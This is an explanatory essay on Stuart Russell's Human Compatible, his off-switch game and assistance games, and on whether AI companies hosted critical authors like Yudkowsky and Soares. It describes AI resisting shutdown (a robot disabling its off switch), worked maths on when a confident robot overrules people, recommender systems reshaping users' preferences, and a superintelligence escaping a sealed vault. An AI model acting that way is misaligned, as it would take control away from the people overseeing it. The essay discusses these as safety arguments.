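Stuart Russell, who had introduced Bostrom's talk at Berkeley in 2014, published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* in October 2019. He argues in the book that AI researchers have been building machines on the wrong principle since the field began, and he proposes another. Bostrom came to AI risk from philosophy and Tegmark from physics, but Russell is a computer scientist, and many of the engineers he was criticising had learned AI from his textbook.

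### No recording from Google or Microsoft

No recording, transcript or first-hand report of Russell presenting *Human Compatible* at Google or Microsoft has turned up. *Stuart Russell's Recent Media Appearances* (2020), from CHAI, the research centre he leads at Berkeley, covers May to September 2020. It lists the annual Turing Lecture, which drew more than 700 people, and a United Nations summit, but no talks at companies.

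This is weak evidence that the companies avoided him. Peter Norvig, his textbook co-author, worked at Google and had hosted Rucker there in 2008, so an invitation would have been easy to arrange. The pandemic also closed most offices in March 2020, five months after the book came out. Russell may have given an unrecorded talk before then, or nobody may have got round to asking him.

The best substitutes for a company author talk are Russell's appearances before business people and AI practitioners. James Manyika, who co-chaired the consulting firm McKinsey's research institute and later became a senior executive at Google, interviewed him for a business audience. McKinsey published two edited versions, the podcast *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI* and the article *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society* (2020). On 3 March 2020 Russell spoke at a robotics industry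 conference run by the news site TechCrunch, according to CITRIS (2020), a University of California research centre that co-sponsored the event.

An April 2020 episode of *Practical AI*, Changelog's podcast for people who build AI systems, is the closest thing to questions from a company's engineers. The interviewer, Chris Benson, was an AI strategist at the defence company Lockheed Martin, and he asked several times what people working in industry should do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) is a useful comparison because it was recorded for listeners already interested in AI safety.

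### Arguing against his own textbook

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the most popular textbook in the field, and more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to Foresight Institute. An engineer who dismisses a philosopher's opinions about AI would find it harder to say that Russell doesn't understand how it works.

Russell told Benson that the first three editions of his textbook had helped to entrench a model he now considers terrible. The first edition, from the mid-1990s, had a section on what would happen if AI succeeded. He described it as a little equivocal: people might lose control or enjoy a golden age, so we should try to be optimistic. He did not decide that the whole approach was mistaken until around 2013.

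The fourth edition of the standard AI textbook was due in shops about a week after the interview with Benson. Its first two chapters explain both the old and new ways of thinking about AI, but the rest teaches the old way because the chapters on how to apply the new one hadn't been written. Russell called the timing awkward. An engineer persuaded by *Human Compatible* in 2020 therefore couldn't learn from the textbook how to build the alternative.

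### The standard model and three principles

Russell uses the term "standard model" for the old approach of building machines that optimise a fixed objective supplied by people. The textbook defines intelligence much as Bostrom and Tegmark do, by how well a machine can be expected to achieve its objectives. Control theory, statistics, operations research and much of economics work the same way, by minimising a cost function or maximising a reward. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that all these fields have the same bug.

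The problem is that people can't state what they want completely and correctly. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved. This matters less in a laboratory, where researchers can reset the machine and try another objective, but a capable enough machine could resist that, as Bostrom had warned. Russell's example is a machine told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, which it could do by getting rid of all the people. Each correction rules out only one terrible plan. If the machine's owners add that it mustn't kill anybody, it could still spend decades persuading people on social media not to have children.

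Soares's broom had the same problem. Russell thinks it can't be solved by finding a better objective to put into the machine, partly because people don't fully know their own preferences. For example, he had never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he couldn't have told a machine whether to buy him one.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes three principles for designing AI. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences about how the future should go. It doesn't know what those preferences are. It learns about them from human behaviour, which includes everything people choose, say and write.

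The mathematical form of this is an assistance game, in which a machine must serve a person's preferences without being certain what they are. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) described an early version with two players, a human who knows how good each outcome is and a robot that doesn't. The robot still aims to maximise that value, so it has an incentive to ask questions before acting. It treats a request for coffee as evidence about what the person wants rather than an order to get coffee regardless of the consequences. If the robot is in an expensive Paris hotel where coffee costs €13, it knows its owner would like some but not how much its owner minds the price, so it asks.

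The third principle grew out of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people specify a reward, such as one point for winning a game, and the machine learns how to get it. In the inverse version, the machine infers what reward would explain somebody's observed behaviour. Russell told Benson that the idea came from work with biologists on how cockroaches and flies move. He couldn't train a simulated insect to walk properly because he didn't know what a real one was optimising.

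### The off-switch game

Like Soares's broom, a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In his September 2020 public lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell illustrated this with a robot that reasons that it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. So it disables its off switch and, as a precaution, Tasers the other customers at Starbucks.

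The off-switch game is a small assistance game that shows how uncertainty could change the robot's mind. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, went through the choices. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or put the plan to a person who can either let it go ahead or press the switch. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability that it's worth −10. If the person knows which it is and decides accordingly, the expected utilities are:

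- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching off: 0
- letting the person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Letting the person decide is best because the person stops the plan in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The robot also has a reason to keep the switch working, since without it the best available option is worth 2, which is 4 less than letting the person decide. Soares's compensating term for the stop button gave the machine no such reason.

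The result depends on the person making the right decision. Russell's robot reasons that the human would switch it off "only if I'm doing something wrong", but real people press the wrong button or don't understand the plan. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*. If *e* is above 0.4, this is less than 2, and the robot does better by going ahead without asking.

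With that margin, a person who is right only two times out of three would still be worth consulting, but the margin shrinks as the robot becomes more confident in its plan. If the robot puts the probability that its plan is good at *p*, and the person's error rate is *e*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is therefore better than acting only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. When *p* is 0.6, the robot will defer to a person who is wrong less than 40 percent of the time, but when *p* is 0.99, it will overrule anyone who is wrong more than 1 percent of the time.

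People would sometimes want a machine to overrule them. A self-driving car on a motorway, for example, shouldn't shut down because a toddler hit the off button. The dangerous robot is one that is sure about what people want and wrong. That could happen if its designers gave it a list of possible human preferences that didn't include the real ones. Watching people for longer would make it more confident about which item on the list was correct, but it would still be wrong. Russell calls his approach provably beneficial, but such a proof holds only under its assumptions, which somebody still has to get right. Leaving a machine enough room for doubt isn't automatic, though it may well be easier than giving it exactly the right objective.

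Manyika made a similar point when he told Russell that the second principle was the big leap, because the premise fails if a machine can fully learn people's preferences. Russell replied that preferences would always change before a machine could finish learning them, and that billions of people want different things. He's probably right that some uncertainty would always remain, but the game requires uncertainty about the particular decision the machine faces. A machine could have no idea whether someone will like durian next year and still be 99 percent sure that the person wants it to go ahead with the plan it has just made.

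Another tension comes from Russell's claim that under his model a more intelligent machine is always better for people, because it will be better at working out what they want. As the machine learns their preferences, it becomes less uncertain about them and has less to gain by letting anyone switch it off. The off switch is therefore a poor backup for a very capable machine, and safety depends almost entirely on whether the machine learned the right preferences.

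### Turning people into predictable clickers

Most of Russell's case hardly changed from one audience to another. CISAC's *Provably beneficial AI* (2017), an abstract for a Stanford talk, already called for a "fundamental reorientation" of the field, more than two years before the book. The talk abstracts in UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and UC Santa Barbara's *2021 Responsible Machine Learning Summit* (2021) open with almost the same sentences. He used the Midas and coffee examples nearly everywhere, along with the example of a trip to Australia, which once took years and would probably have killed the traveller. He used the trip with both McKinsey and the public to show how cheap AI could make everything else. At TechCrunch, he made his usual point about incomplete objectives under a fairly alarming title, "Saving Humanity from AI".

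Russell's claim about social media is a better test of whether he tailored his talks to his hosts, because in it he accuses some of the companies that host authors. Google owns YouTube, which makes money by recommending videos and selling advertisements alongside them. A speaker who wanted to be invited back might have left the claim out.

Russell gave the full claim to the Future of Life Institute in October 2019. Social media platforms use algorithms to choose what people see, with the objective of maximising clicks. Russell said that these algorithms turn users into "predictable clickers", whereas most people assume that they show users what they already like and at worst narrow their interests. The algorithms feed users material slightly to one side of their current views and gradually move them towards an extreme, where their clicks are easier to predict and so worth more money. Russell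 sees this as the standard model already failing with fairly simple machines. In his view, the objective was wrong, and nobody can switch the systems off because too much money depends on them.

This could happen without anybody intending it. Suppose someone clicks on 50 percent of moderate articles and 40 percent of extreme ones, but after 20 extreme articles starts clicking on 80 percent of those. A system that shows them 100 moderate articles gets 50 clicks. One that shows them 100 extreme articles gets 8 clicks from the first 20 and 64 from the other 80, for a total of 72. A system that always picks the article most likely to get the next click will stay with moderate ones, but one that learns to maximise clicks over all 100 articles can learn to show extreme ones, because changing the reader leads to more clicks.

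Russell told Benson that a supervised learning algorithm, which learns from labelled examples, will more or less learn what people want, while a reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to change what they want. The distinction is a bit too neat, because a company can retrain a supervised system every day on clicks that its own recommendations have influenced. But it gave practitioners a specific design choice to examine.

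In most other ways Russell was harsher with Benson than with the Future of Life Institute. He said that the algorithms reach far more people, for far longer each day, than Stalin ever could, and that Hitler did what he did with words. He wanted governments to regulate public-facing algorithms somewhat like medicines, with testing before release. So he didn't soften the claim for people who build AI, though this may have been easier because Benson worked for a company that makes fighter jets and doesn't run a social network.

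The McKinsey versions are much gentler. The article doesn't mention the claim. In the podcast, content selection comes up only as a good place to build a demonstration of the new model, one "sensitive to possible negative consequences". Russell also cites Facebook's profiles of a couple of billion people as evidence that a machine could feasibly learn what everyone on Earth wants, though the profiles could equally have illustrated the danger. Neither version includes a call for regulation.

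Each McKinsey version has passages that the other lacks, so the editors clearly cut a good deal, and they may have cut this claim. The published versions therefore don't establish that Russell went easy on executives. By September he was showing the public a slide headed "Social media catastrophe". If he did soften the claim for anyone, it was for a consulting firm's readers, but we would need the unedited conversation to tell.

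He offered little evidence. Speaking to the Future of Life Institute, he said that the algorithms "seem to have figured out" how to modify people and that those at the extremes are "apparently" more predictable. With Benson he dropped the qualifications and said that the algorithms had done this. He cited no experiment in either interview. Establishing the claim would require showing that platforms' systems optimise clicks over periods long enough for changing people to raise the total, that their feeds do change people, and that the changed people are easier to predict.

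Academics working with Meta tested part of this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. For three months, they showed some users posts in chronological order instead of the order the algorithm chose. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation didn't measurably change. This counts against a strong and rapid effect but doesn't rule out a slow one, since the users had already spent years with the algorithm and three months may be too short to undo that. The experiment also wasn't designed to measure how predictable users' clicks were. Russell's account of what such a system could learn to do is a plausible hypothesis, but he presented it to practitioners as fact.

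If the claim is true, it is also a problem for his own solution. In the example, the reader really does come to prefer extreme articles. If a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, changing them might likewise be easier than satisfying the ones people started with. Its designers would need to decide whether the earlier or the later preferences count, and the three principles don't settle that. Russell has said that parts of the problem remain unsolved. The abstract of a later Oxford talk, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Colloquium*, calls assistance games promising and mentions open questions, some of them familiar to moral philosophers.

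### Objections and replies

Benson asked about Asimov's laws of robotics, which people often suggested to him as a way to keep machines from hurting anyone. Russell answered that a car obeying the first law would never leave the garage, which was close to the remark Yudkowsky had credited to Norvig. He preferred a machine that would weigh the risk of a journey against the passenger's wish to get somewhere, as people do.

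Lucas Perry, interviewing Russell for the Future of Life Institute, asked whether it would be safer to build only narrow tools. Russell doubted that such tools form a coherent category. In the 1990s, Yann LeCun worked on a system at the telephone company AT&T to read the handwriting on cheques. This was a very narrow task, but the method he developed for it became a foundation of modern AI. Russell added that many useful tools have to be agents, meaning systems that perceive the world and act on it, such as a robot that looks after the house and the dog. LeCun's work shows that narrow products can produce general techniques, so a policy of building only tools wouldn't stop the field from advancing. It doesn't show that the tools themselves are dangerous, since the cheque reader was not.

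Perry also raised Stuart Armstrong's argument that nobody can infer what people want from what they do without assuming something about how rational they are. As an extreme example, Russell said it's logically possible that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing excellent moves by mistake. He proposed assuming that people are at least rational enough to generally make the right choice when it's obvious. If someone takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, a machine can infer that they prefer the money, and it can work from easy cases like that towards harder ones.

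This is a reasonable reply to the puzzle about Kasparov, and people often infer one another's wishes this way. It helps less when people regret the obvious choice. Someone who watches videos until three in the morning has chosen the next one over sleep twenty times, and a machine has to decide whether that was a preference or a weakness. Russell accepts that the machine would need a good theory of human error, and says psychology will therefore be essential. He points out that the Go champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against DeepMind's AlphaGo although he wanted to win. But any mistake in the theory would lead the machine to misjudge what people want and act on that misjudgment.

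When Benson asked how the proposal would work with current deep learning systems and with more general ones later, Russell said that bigger networks and more data wouldn't lead to general intelligence, because deep learning systems can't reason or accumulate knowledge. He added that people were talking a lot of "drivel" about them. His forecast has held up poorly, since systems built around very large networks now prove hard theorems. He was more accurate two months earlier, when he told the Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics organisation, that he saw learning from data and logical reasoning starting to come together. Some of the best mathematical results now come from neural networks working with logic-based proof checkers. His argument about objectives doesn't depend on the forecast, except that people have had less time to act on it than he expected.

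### What he asked engineers to do

Benson asked how a practitioner who had learned to build neural networks should prepare for the new model. Russell told him to start with the loss function, the formula that scores a system's mistakes during training. Engineers who don't think about it usually end up with one that treats every mistake as equally bad. In a well-known set of labelled images, the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier are separate categories, and confusing them harms nobody. Russell blamed a uniform loss function for an error in which Google's image software labelled a person as a gorilla. He described the error as innocent but enormously damaging to the company's reputation.

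Weighting errors by how harmful they are can reverse a decision. Suppose an app is 90 percent sure that a mushroom is edible. If all errors count the same, it should answer "edible". If eating a poisonous mushroom is 1,000 times worse than throwing away a good one, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for answering "edible" and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for answering "poisonous", so it should answer "poisonous". With 20,000 categories, a full table of such losses has 400 million entries, and nobody knows what most of them should be. Russell advised treating the table as uncertain and building systems that can ask about it, or decline to answer when a mistake could be serious. This was his most practical advice in these appearances, and he explained it with an embarrassing failure at Google. Politeness probably wouldn't have stopped him from using the same example at Google.

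Russell also told practitioners to think about everything their system could cause to happen. A Go program that only moves pieces on a simulated board is fairly safe, while one that talks to the public could affect almost anything. He disliked the term "AI ethics". Like Tegmark, he treated safety as part of ordinary engineering, and he said civil engineers don't have a separate team of ethicists to remind them that bridges shouldn't fall down. He also argued that a domestic robot that checks before cooking the cat for dinner will sell better and cost less to insure.

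That argument works for failures a customer can see, but a recommendation system that changes its users may be very profitable, which is presumably why Russell also wanted regulation. He expected AI researchers to accept his view eventually and say they had always held it. Some of his programme has since become routine. Developers now train language models partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, which is a way of learning preferences from behaviour. But they commonly turn those judgments into a score and train the model to maximise it, so the model is still optimising an objective that someone else has fixed.

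## Author talks and the AI companies, 2020 to 2026

Seven other well-known books about AI or humanity's long-term future came out between 2020 and 2025. As with Russell's book, no recording, transcript or first-hand report has turned up of any author presenting one of them to a company's staff. Such talks may still have taken place, since companies keep some visits private, and the pandemic and Google's 2022 approval rules may have reduced the number of recordings. The authors' other appearances show which audiences they reached, and some of those were close to the industry.

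### Seven books

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, published *The Precipice* in March 2020, the month most offices closed. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with AI by far the largest single source at one in ten. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, advertised its online discussion as *Toby Ord on "The Precipice"*. The blurb starts with the first atomic test in 1945, which suits NTI's focus, but Ord himself dates the whole dangerous era from that test, so he had no need to change his argument for the event.

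Brian Christian has the clearest links to the companies. His book *The Alignment Problem*, also from 2020, is a history of the people working on AI ethics and safety. A biography that the University of Chicago used for a talk in February 2021 mentions lectures at Google, Facebook and Microsoft but gives no dates. The lectures may well date from 2016 to 2018, since Christian had already written two popular books about computers before *The Alignment Problem*. His *Recent Public Appearances* for those years lists software developers' conferences in Poland, Sweden and Norway and a computing society's meeting in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters.

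The launch of *The Alignment Problem* is better documented. CHAI's *Watch the Book Launch of The Alignment Problem* (2020) describes an online event on 21 October 2020. Russell introduced Christian, and the journalist Nora Young interviewed him and took the audience's questions. The audience was probably friendly, since the book reports on work by some of CHAI's researchers.

A year later, according to CHAI's *Brian Christian* (2021), Christian gave a keynote at the member summit of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software and whose members include most of the big technology companies. He talked about what the open-source community could do for AI safety, which suited an audience that could act on his requests but also made it easy to flatter them. Publishing a model lets more people look for its faults, but it also lets anyone strip out its safeguards, and CHAI's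 summary doesn't record whether Christian raised the second point. Later that month Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, named Christian's book as one of five that had inspired him in 2021, so its argument had reached the top of Microsoft even if Christian never gave the talk there.

William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022. He argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is the moral priority of our time. The London School of Economics' *What We Owe the Future* (2023) has a recording of almost 98 minutes. It covers engineered pandemics, climate change and technological stagnation as well as AI, so even a complete recording from a company might contain only a few minutes about AI.

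Two of the authors worked in the industry themselves. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was running the start-up Inflection AI when he published *The Coming Wave* in September 2023. Intelligence Squared held a public event with him that month and listed Microsoft and Nvidia among Inflection's investors. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, recorded another event with him. Microsoft hired him in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business, so he would have given any later talk to its staff as an executive. Ray Kurzweil was still working for Google when *The Singularity Is Nearer* came out in 2024, so any talk he gave there about the book would have been to colleagues.

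Bostrom's next big book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), is about what people would do if technology had solved all practical problems. Online Perspectives' *Fireside Chat with Nick Bostrom* was a half-hour moderated conversation for members of a business group, the Presidents Institute, about "life and leadership" in such a world. Leadership isn't much of a theme in the book, so the organisers probably added it for their business audience.

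The table's second column covers talks to a company's own staff, and the remaining columns describe the best-documented event of another kind.

| Book | Talk to company staff | Other event | Date | Format | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice* | Not established | NTI | Not established | Online discussion | Not established |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Not established (undated lectures at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, perhaps on earlier books) | Linux Foundation summit | November 2021 | Keynote | Not established |
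| *What We Owe the Future* | Not established | LSE | 22 May 2023 | Public conversation | Yes |
| *The Coming Wave* | Not established | Stanford HAI | Not established | Talk and interview | Yes |
| *Deep Utopia* | Not established | Presidents Institute | Not established | Online interview | Not established |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Not established (author worked at Google) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
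| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Not established | Harvard | 11 March 2026 | Public conversation | Not established |

### A book that asks its hosts to stop

Most of these authors ask for care, research or reflection, so a company can host them without much awkwardness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, however, want companies to stop developing superintelligence. Penguin, their British publisher, presents their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a call for an immediate halt.

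In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claim that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They add that they "do not mean that as hyperbole", and that people can still prevent it because the machine doesn't exist yet.

Albergotti (2025) interviewed Yudkowsky and Soares for the news site Semafor and summarised their argument in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. They compare making a large language model to alchemy because, they say, engineers grow the model by training it and don't understand the result. When a model does something unintended, the company corrects it with more training or with standing instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those methods to fail at some point, when a model is capable enough to ignore them and pursue an aim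 that nobody chose or can predict.

Soares thinks this would be fatal because healthy, flourishing people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Suppose a machine's goal is to have as much computing power as possible. A field can grow food or hold solar panels, and if the goal gives no weight to people's lives, the machine would use the field for panels however small the gain.

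One objection is that a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by sparing people. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that could collect the rest might leave ours alone if it cared about people even slightly. Yudkowsky has answered that a small loss can still be refused, because someone with $170 billion won't hand a stranger $77, although the proportion is the same. His answer is right about a machine that doesn't care at all, but less convincing about one trained on human writing and human approval, which might pick up a weak, distorted concern for people. Even then, the authors have reason to doubt that such a concern would leave anyone living a life they'd want.

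The last step in the argument is that people would lose. Albergotti reports the authors' view that the world is too networked for any kill switch to work, and that a model sealed in a vault with no outside connection would talk someone into letting it out, much as Vinge's prisoner would have escaped. The authors expect people to disappear without a war like the ones in films.

Albergotti found the case impossible to disprove and thought the outcome possible but very unlikely. He's right that nobody can safely test the final step, though researchers can test some of the earlier ones, such as whether training produces aims that nobody intended. He also suggested that models were too unpredictable for companies to use for anything very important, but software companies now rely on them for much of their code.

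He also quoted an anonymous computational physicist who expects advanced AI to stay flawed, because a machine that corrects its own mistakes does so with the same imperfect mind. The physicist describes a machine that is almost certain the Earth is flat and reasons by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. If it starts with odds of a trillion to one in favour of a flat Earth, an observation that is 1,000 times likelier on a round Earth cuts those odds to a billion to one, and four such independent observations make them even. Evidence can therefore correct a stubborn error, unless the machine decides that conspirators would have faked it. The evidence is then about equally likely whether the Earth is round or flat, and the odds hardly move. The physicist thinks AI would be especially prone to such errors in tasks nobody built it to do, such as conquering the planet.

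This objection is a good reason to doubt that a machine would be perfect, but to win it only has to be better than the people opposing it, who also make mistakes. The objection is strongest for a first attempt at something with no chance to practise, but there it also applies to people. Soares made the same point at Google about their first attempt to align a superintelligence.

An engineer might also reject the authors' confidence and still take the request seriously. Albergotti mentions a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 AI experts whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5 percent. That is far from "everyone dies", but a 5 percent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. To decide whether a halt is worth it, the engineer would also need to know how much it would lower that chance, and how many people would die waiting for medicines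 that AI might have helped to find.

The conditional form of the claim makes it easier for a company to listen to. If the danger comes from anyone building a superintelligence, one company's decision to stop doesn't remove it. Suppose five developers each have an independent 50 percent chance of building one in the next twenty years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. If one of them closes, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. An executive could therefore agree with the whole book, say that governments must act, and keep developing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that as a reason to continue. According to Albergotti, they think even Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever started in order to build superintelligence safely, should shut down.

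### Where Soares spoke

The authors wrote that they hoped to rally "key decision-makers and regular people", so engineers weren't their main audience. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) describes getting everyone talking, not just policymakers and technical people, as one of the book's main goals. It lists launch coverage ranging from a *New York Times* technology podcast to *War Room*, the political strategist Steve Bannon's podcast.

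People who preordered the book could join two online events before it came out on 16 September 2025: a conversation between Soares and the blogger Tim Urban, and a question session with both authors. Soares made most of the documented appearances after that. Bay Area Science's *Understanding AI* (2025) lists him at Manny's, a San Francisco events venue, on 28 October, with tickets at $18, or $9 online. He appeared with Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, at Harvard on 11 March 2026, according to Harvard (2026). *Nate Soares — If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* paired him with Jon Wolfsthal, a specialist in nuclear weapons policy, in Washington.

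*Q&A with Nate Soares, co-author of 'If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies'* was held at Mox, another San Francisco venue, and 46 people attended. Entry was free, dinner cost $28, and questions came last, after an hour of eating and mingling. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in the city, so their employees could hear Soares at Mox or Manny's without an invitation, and could question him without colleagues or a company camera around. There is no public list of attendees, and no written record of the questions has turned up.

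The publicity for the Harvard, Washington and Manny's events repeats the publisher's text nearly word for word, so it doesn't show whether Soares adjusted the talk. An interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, gives a better idea of how he addressed people who make policy. Asked how superintelligence differs from current AI, he began by saying that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had set out to make machines smarter than people, not to make chatbots. This is useful for a diplomat, who may know AI only as a chatbot, but staff at those companies already know it, so he could leave it out of a talk there without softening his argument.

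In 2017 Soares had encouraged Google's engineers to try the alignment problems themselves. To be consistent with the book, he would now have to tell a similar audience to stop building, or at least to support a government that made them stop. If he asked only for more safety research, he would clearly be tailoring his message to the audience. No public record has come to light of a company inviting either author, turning one away or receiving one privately. Soares used to work at Microsoft and Google, so he presumably still knew people who could have proposed him as a speaker.

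### The OpenAI Forum

OpenAI runs a series called the OpenAI Forum, which hosts talks and panels and posts many of them online. Unlike Talks at Google, it draws its audience from a community of people outside the company, so guests speak more to the public or other experts than to the people training the models.

The Forum has hosted authors. OpenAI's *Virtual Event* advertised a 2024 conversation with the novelist Emily St. John Mandel that included time for questions. Mandel's *Station Eleven* is about a pandemic that kills most of humanity, but the advertised subject was writing, especially how to tell a story out of chronological order.

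In October and November 2026 the programme was mostly about uses of AI. OpenAI lists sessions on finding missed matches in records of whale sharks, on one-person businesses and on medical education in Thailand, and representatives of 23 teams attended a sports summit. On 20 November Rachel Lipson discussed *The New American Frontier*, a book about the jobs created by building the infrastructure for AI and other technologies. The people in it include technicians who make refrigerators for quantum computers in Colorado and electricians who install home batteries in Texas. Lipson wanted community colleges, employers and public agencies to open that work to more people through paid apprenticeships. Like Soares, she was asking who gets a say in a technology that will affect everyone, but her proposal depends on the building continuing.

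Charlie Camosy came closer to criticising the host's product, which talks like a person. In a session on 16 October, according to OpenAI's summary, he spoke about human dignity from a Catholic perspective and warned against treating AI as a person or people as machines. He thought both habits could distort how people value human life and leave them more isolated. The Forum also covered catastrophic risks ten days later, when a panel on biological threats discussed safeguards in models and the screening of orders for synthetic genes.

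No author who expects AI to escape human control appears in those two months of listings. One item, from 17 November, is labelled "AI Safety" but has no description. The programme has run for years, so two months of listings can't show whether OpenAI ever invited such an author.

### Why a company might host its critics

Chris Nicholson, who hosts many of the Forum's sessions, opened one by calling it "a place for serious conversation" about how AI is being used, according to OpenAI's transcript. That is roughly the argument for openness, which holds that a company changing other people's lives should listen to them and that its staff should hear arguments they wouldn't hear from one another.

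The less generous view is that talks improve a company's reputation with little effort. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term "ethics bluewashing" for superficial measures that make an organisation look more ethical than it is, and he says part of their appeal is that they cost less than real change. An author talk would fit the description well. It takes an hour and commits the company to nothing, and the video stays online as evidence that the company listened. Who invites the authors may also matter. Natalie Cone, who introduces herself in another OpenAI transcript as the Forum's community architect, belongs to the Global Affairs team, which handles the company's relations with governments and the public. At Google, volunteers from across the company ran the talks for years, and an engineer who volunteers in order to meet a favourite author isn't trying to manage the company's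 image.

Neither Nicholson nor Floridi was discussing talks by critics in particular. Their views are also compatible, since a company can enjoy the credit for a conversation that its staff take seriously. One way to tell which view better fits a company is to look at what its guests want. A company that cares only about its image should prefer critics whose requests are easy to grant, while one that wants to be challenged should sometimes invite people like Soares. The best evidence of openness would be a private visit, because the company gains no publicity from it, but private visits leave no record. Judging from published videos alone may therefore make companies look more concerned with their image than they are.

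Critics of the harms AI does now are another test, because they tend to criticize products the company already sells. Google had hosted at least one before this period, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who spoke there in 2016 about *Weapons of Math Destruction*, her book on unfair algorithms in areas such as hiring and lending. There is little record of company talks by later critics. Commonwealth Club's *Karen Hao* (2025) advertises a public event in San Francisco with Hao, a journalist whose book *Empire of AI* investigates OpenAI and the industry's harm to people and the environment. It isn't established whether any AI company invited Hao.

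SRI's *PARC Forum* recorded the journalist Parmy Olson discussing *Supremacy*, her book about the race between AI companies, with the head of SRI's computing division. Olson said that a lot would depend on whether anyone invests in safeguards. SRI is a Silicon Valley research institute, so her audience was technical, but it is not one of the companies in the race. The astrophysicist Adam Becker, who attacked Silicon Valley's hopes and fears about superintelligence in a 2025 book, lists Google among past hosts in *Talks and events*. He gives no date, so the talk may have been about his first book, on quantum physics, which is a much easier subject to present at Google.

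Google was less welcoming to a critic on its own staff. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues on the dangers of large language models. In *Moving beyond the fairness rhetoric in machine learning*, Gebru recounts that the company asked her to retract the paper and then fired her in December 2020, citing an email about its treatment of women and Black people. Google said that it had accepted her resignation and that the paper fell short of its standards. Her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, lost her job the following February. Visiting authors don't risk their jobs when they criticise the host, and their talks don't delay a product, so a company's politeness towards them is not a reliable guide to how it handles the same criticism from its staff.

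### Staff speak for themselves

Staff had spoken out about AI long before 2026. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. The employees objected to a military use of existing technology. Public warnings by AI company staff about losing control of AI became common later.

Geoffrey Hinton, who told Bostrom in 2015 that the prospect of discovery was too sweet to give up, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. That month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the short public statement on extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares also signed. After that, a visiting author who told staff at one of these companies that their work might kill everyone was repeating a warning their own chief executive had signed, which may be another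 reason such visits are harder to find. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk publicly without retaliation.

Some employees also took questions from outsiders, reversing the usual arrangement. Leiden University advertised *Live Q&A with OpenAI*, a two-hour evening on AI and existential risk with three OpenAI researchers, in the Netherlands and online on 27 September. Questions on the flyer included whether AI could derail society and how people could stay in control of systems smarter than themselves, both of which Bostrom had raised in 2014.

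The largest such statement came in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. Good described this process in 1965. The request is much milder than Yudkowsky and Soares's, because people can want the ability to slow down without wanting to stop. Someone who thinks their book is badly overstated could still sign the letter.

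No evidence shows that Bostrom's lunchtime talk led to those 1,100 signatures. The signatories had seen the systems improve in their own work, heard their employers describe the danger and had years of public argument to read. Some had probably seen an author talk as well. To find out whether it made a difference, somebody would have to ask both them and the colleagues who saw the same talk and didn't sign.
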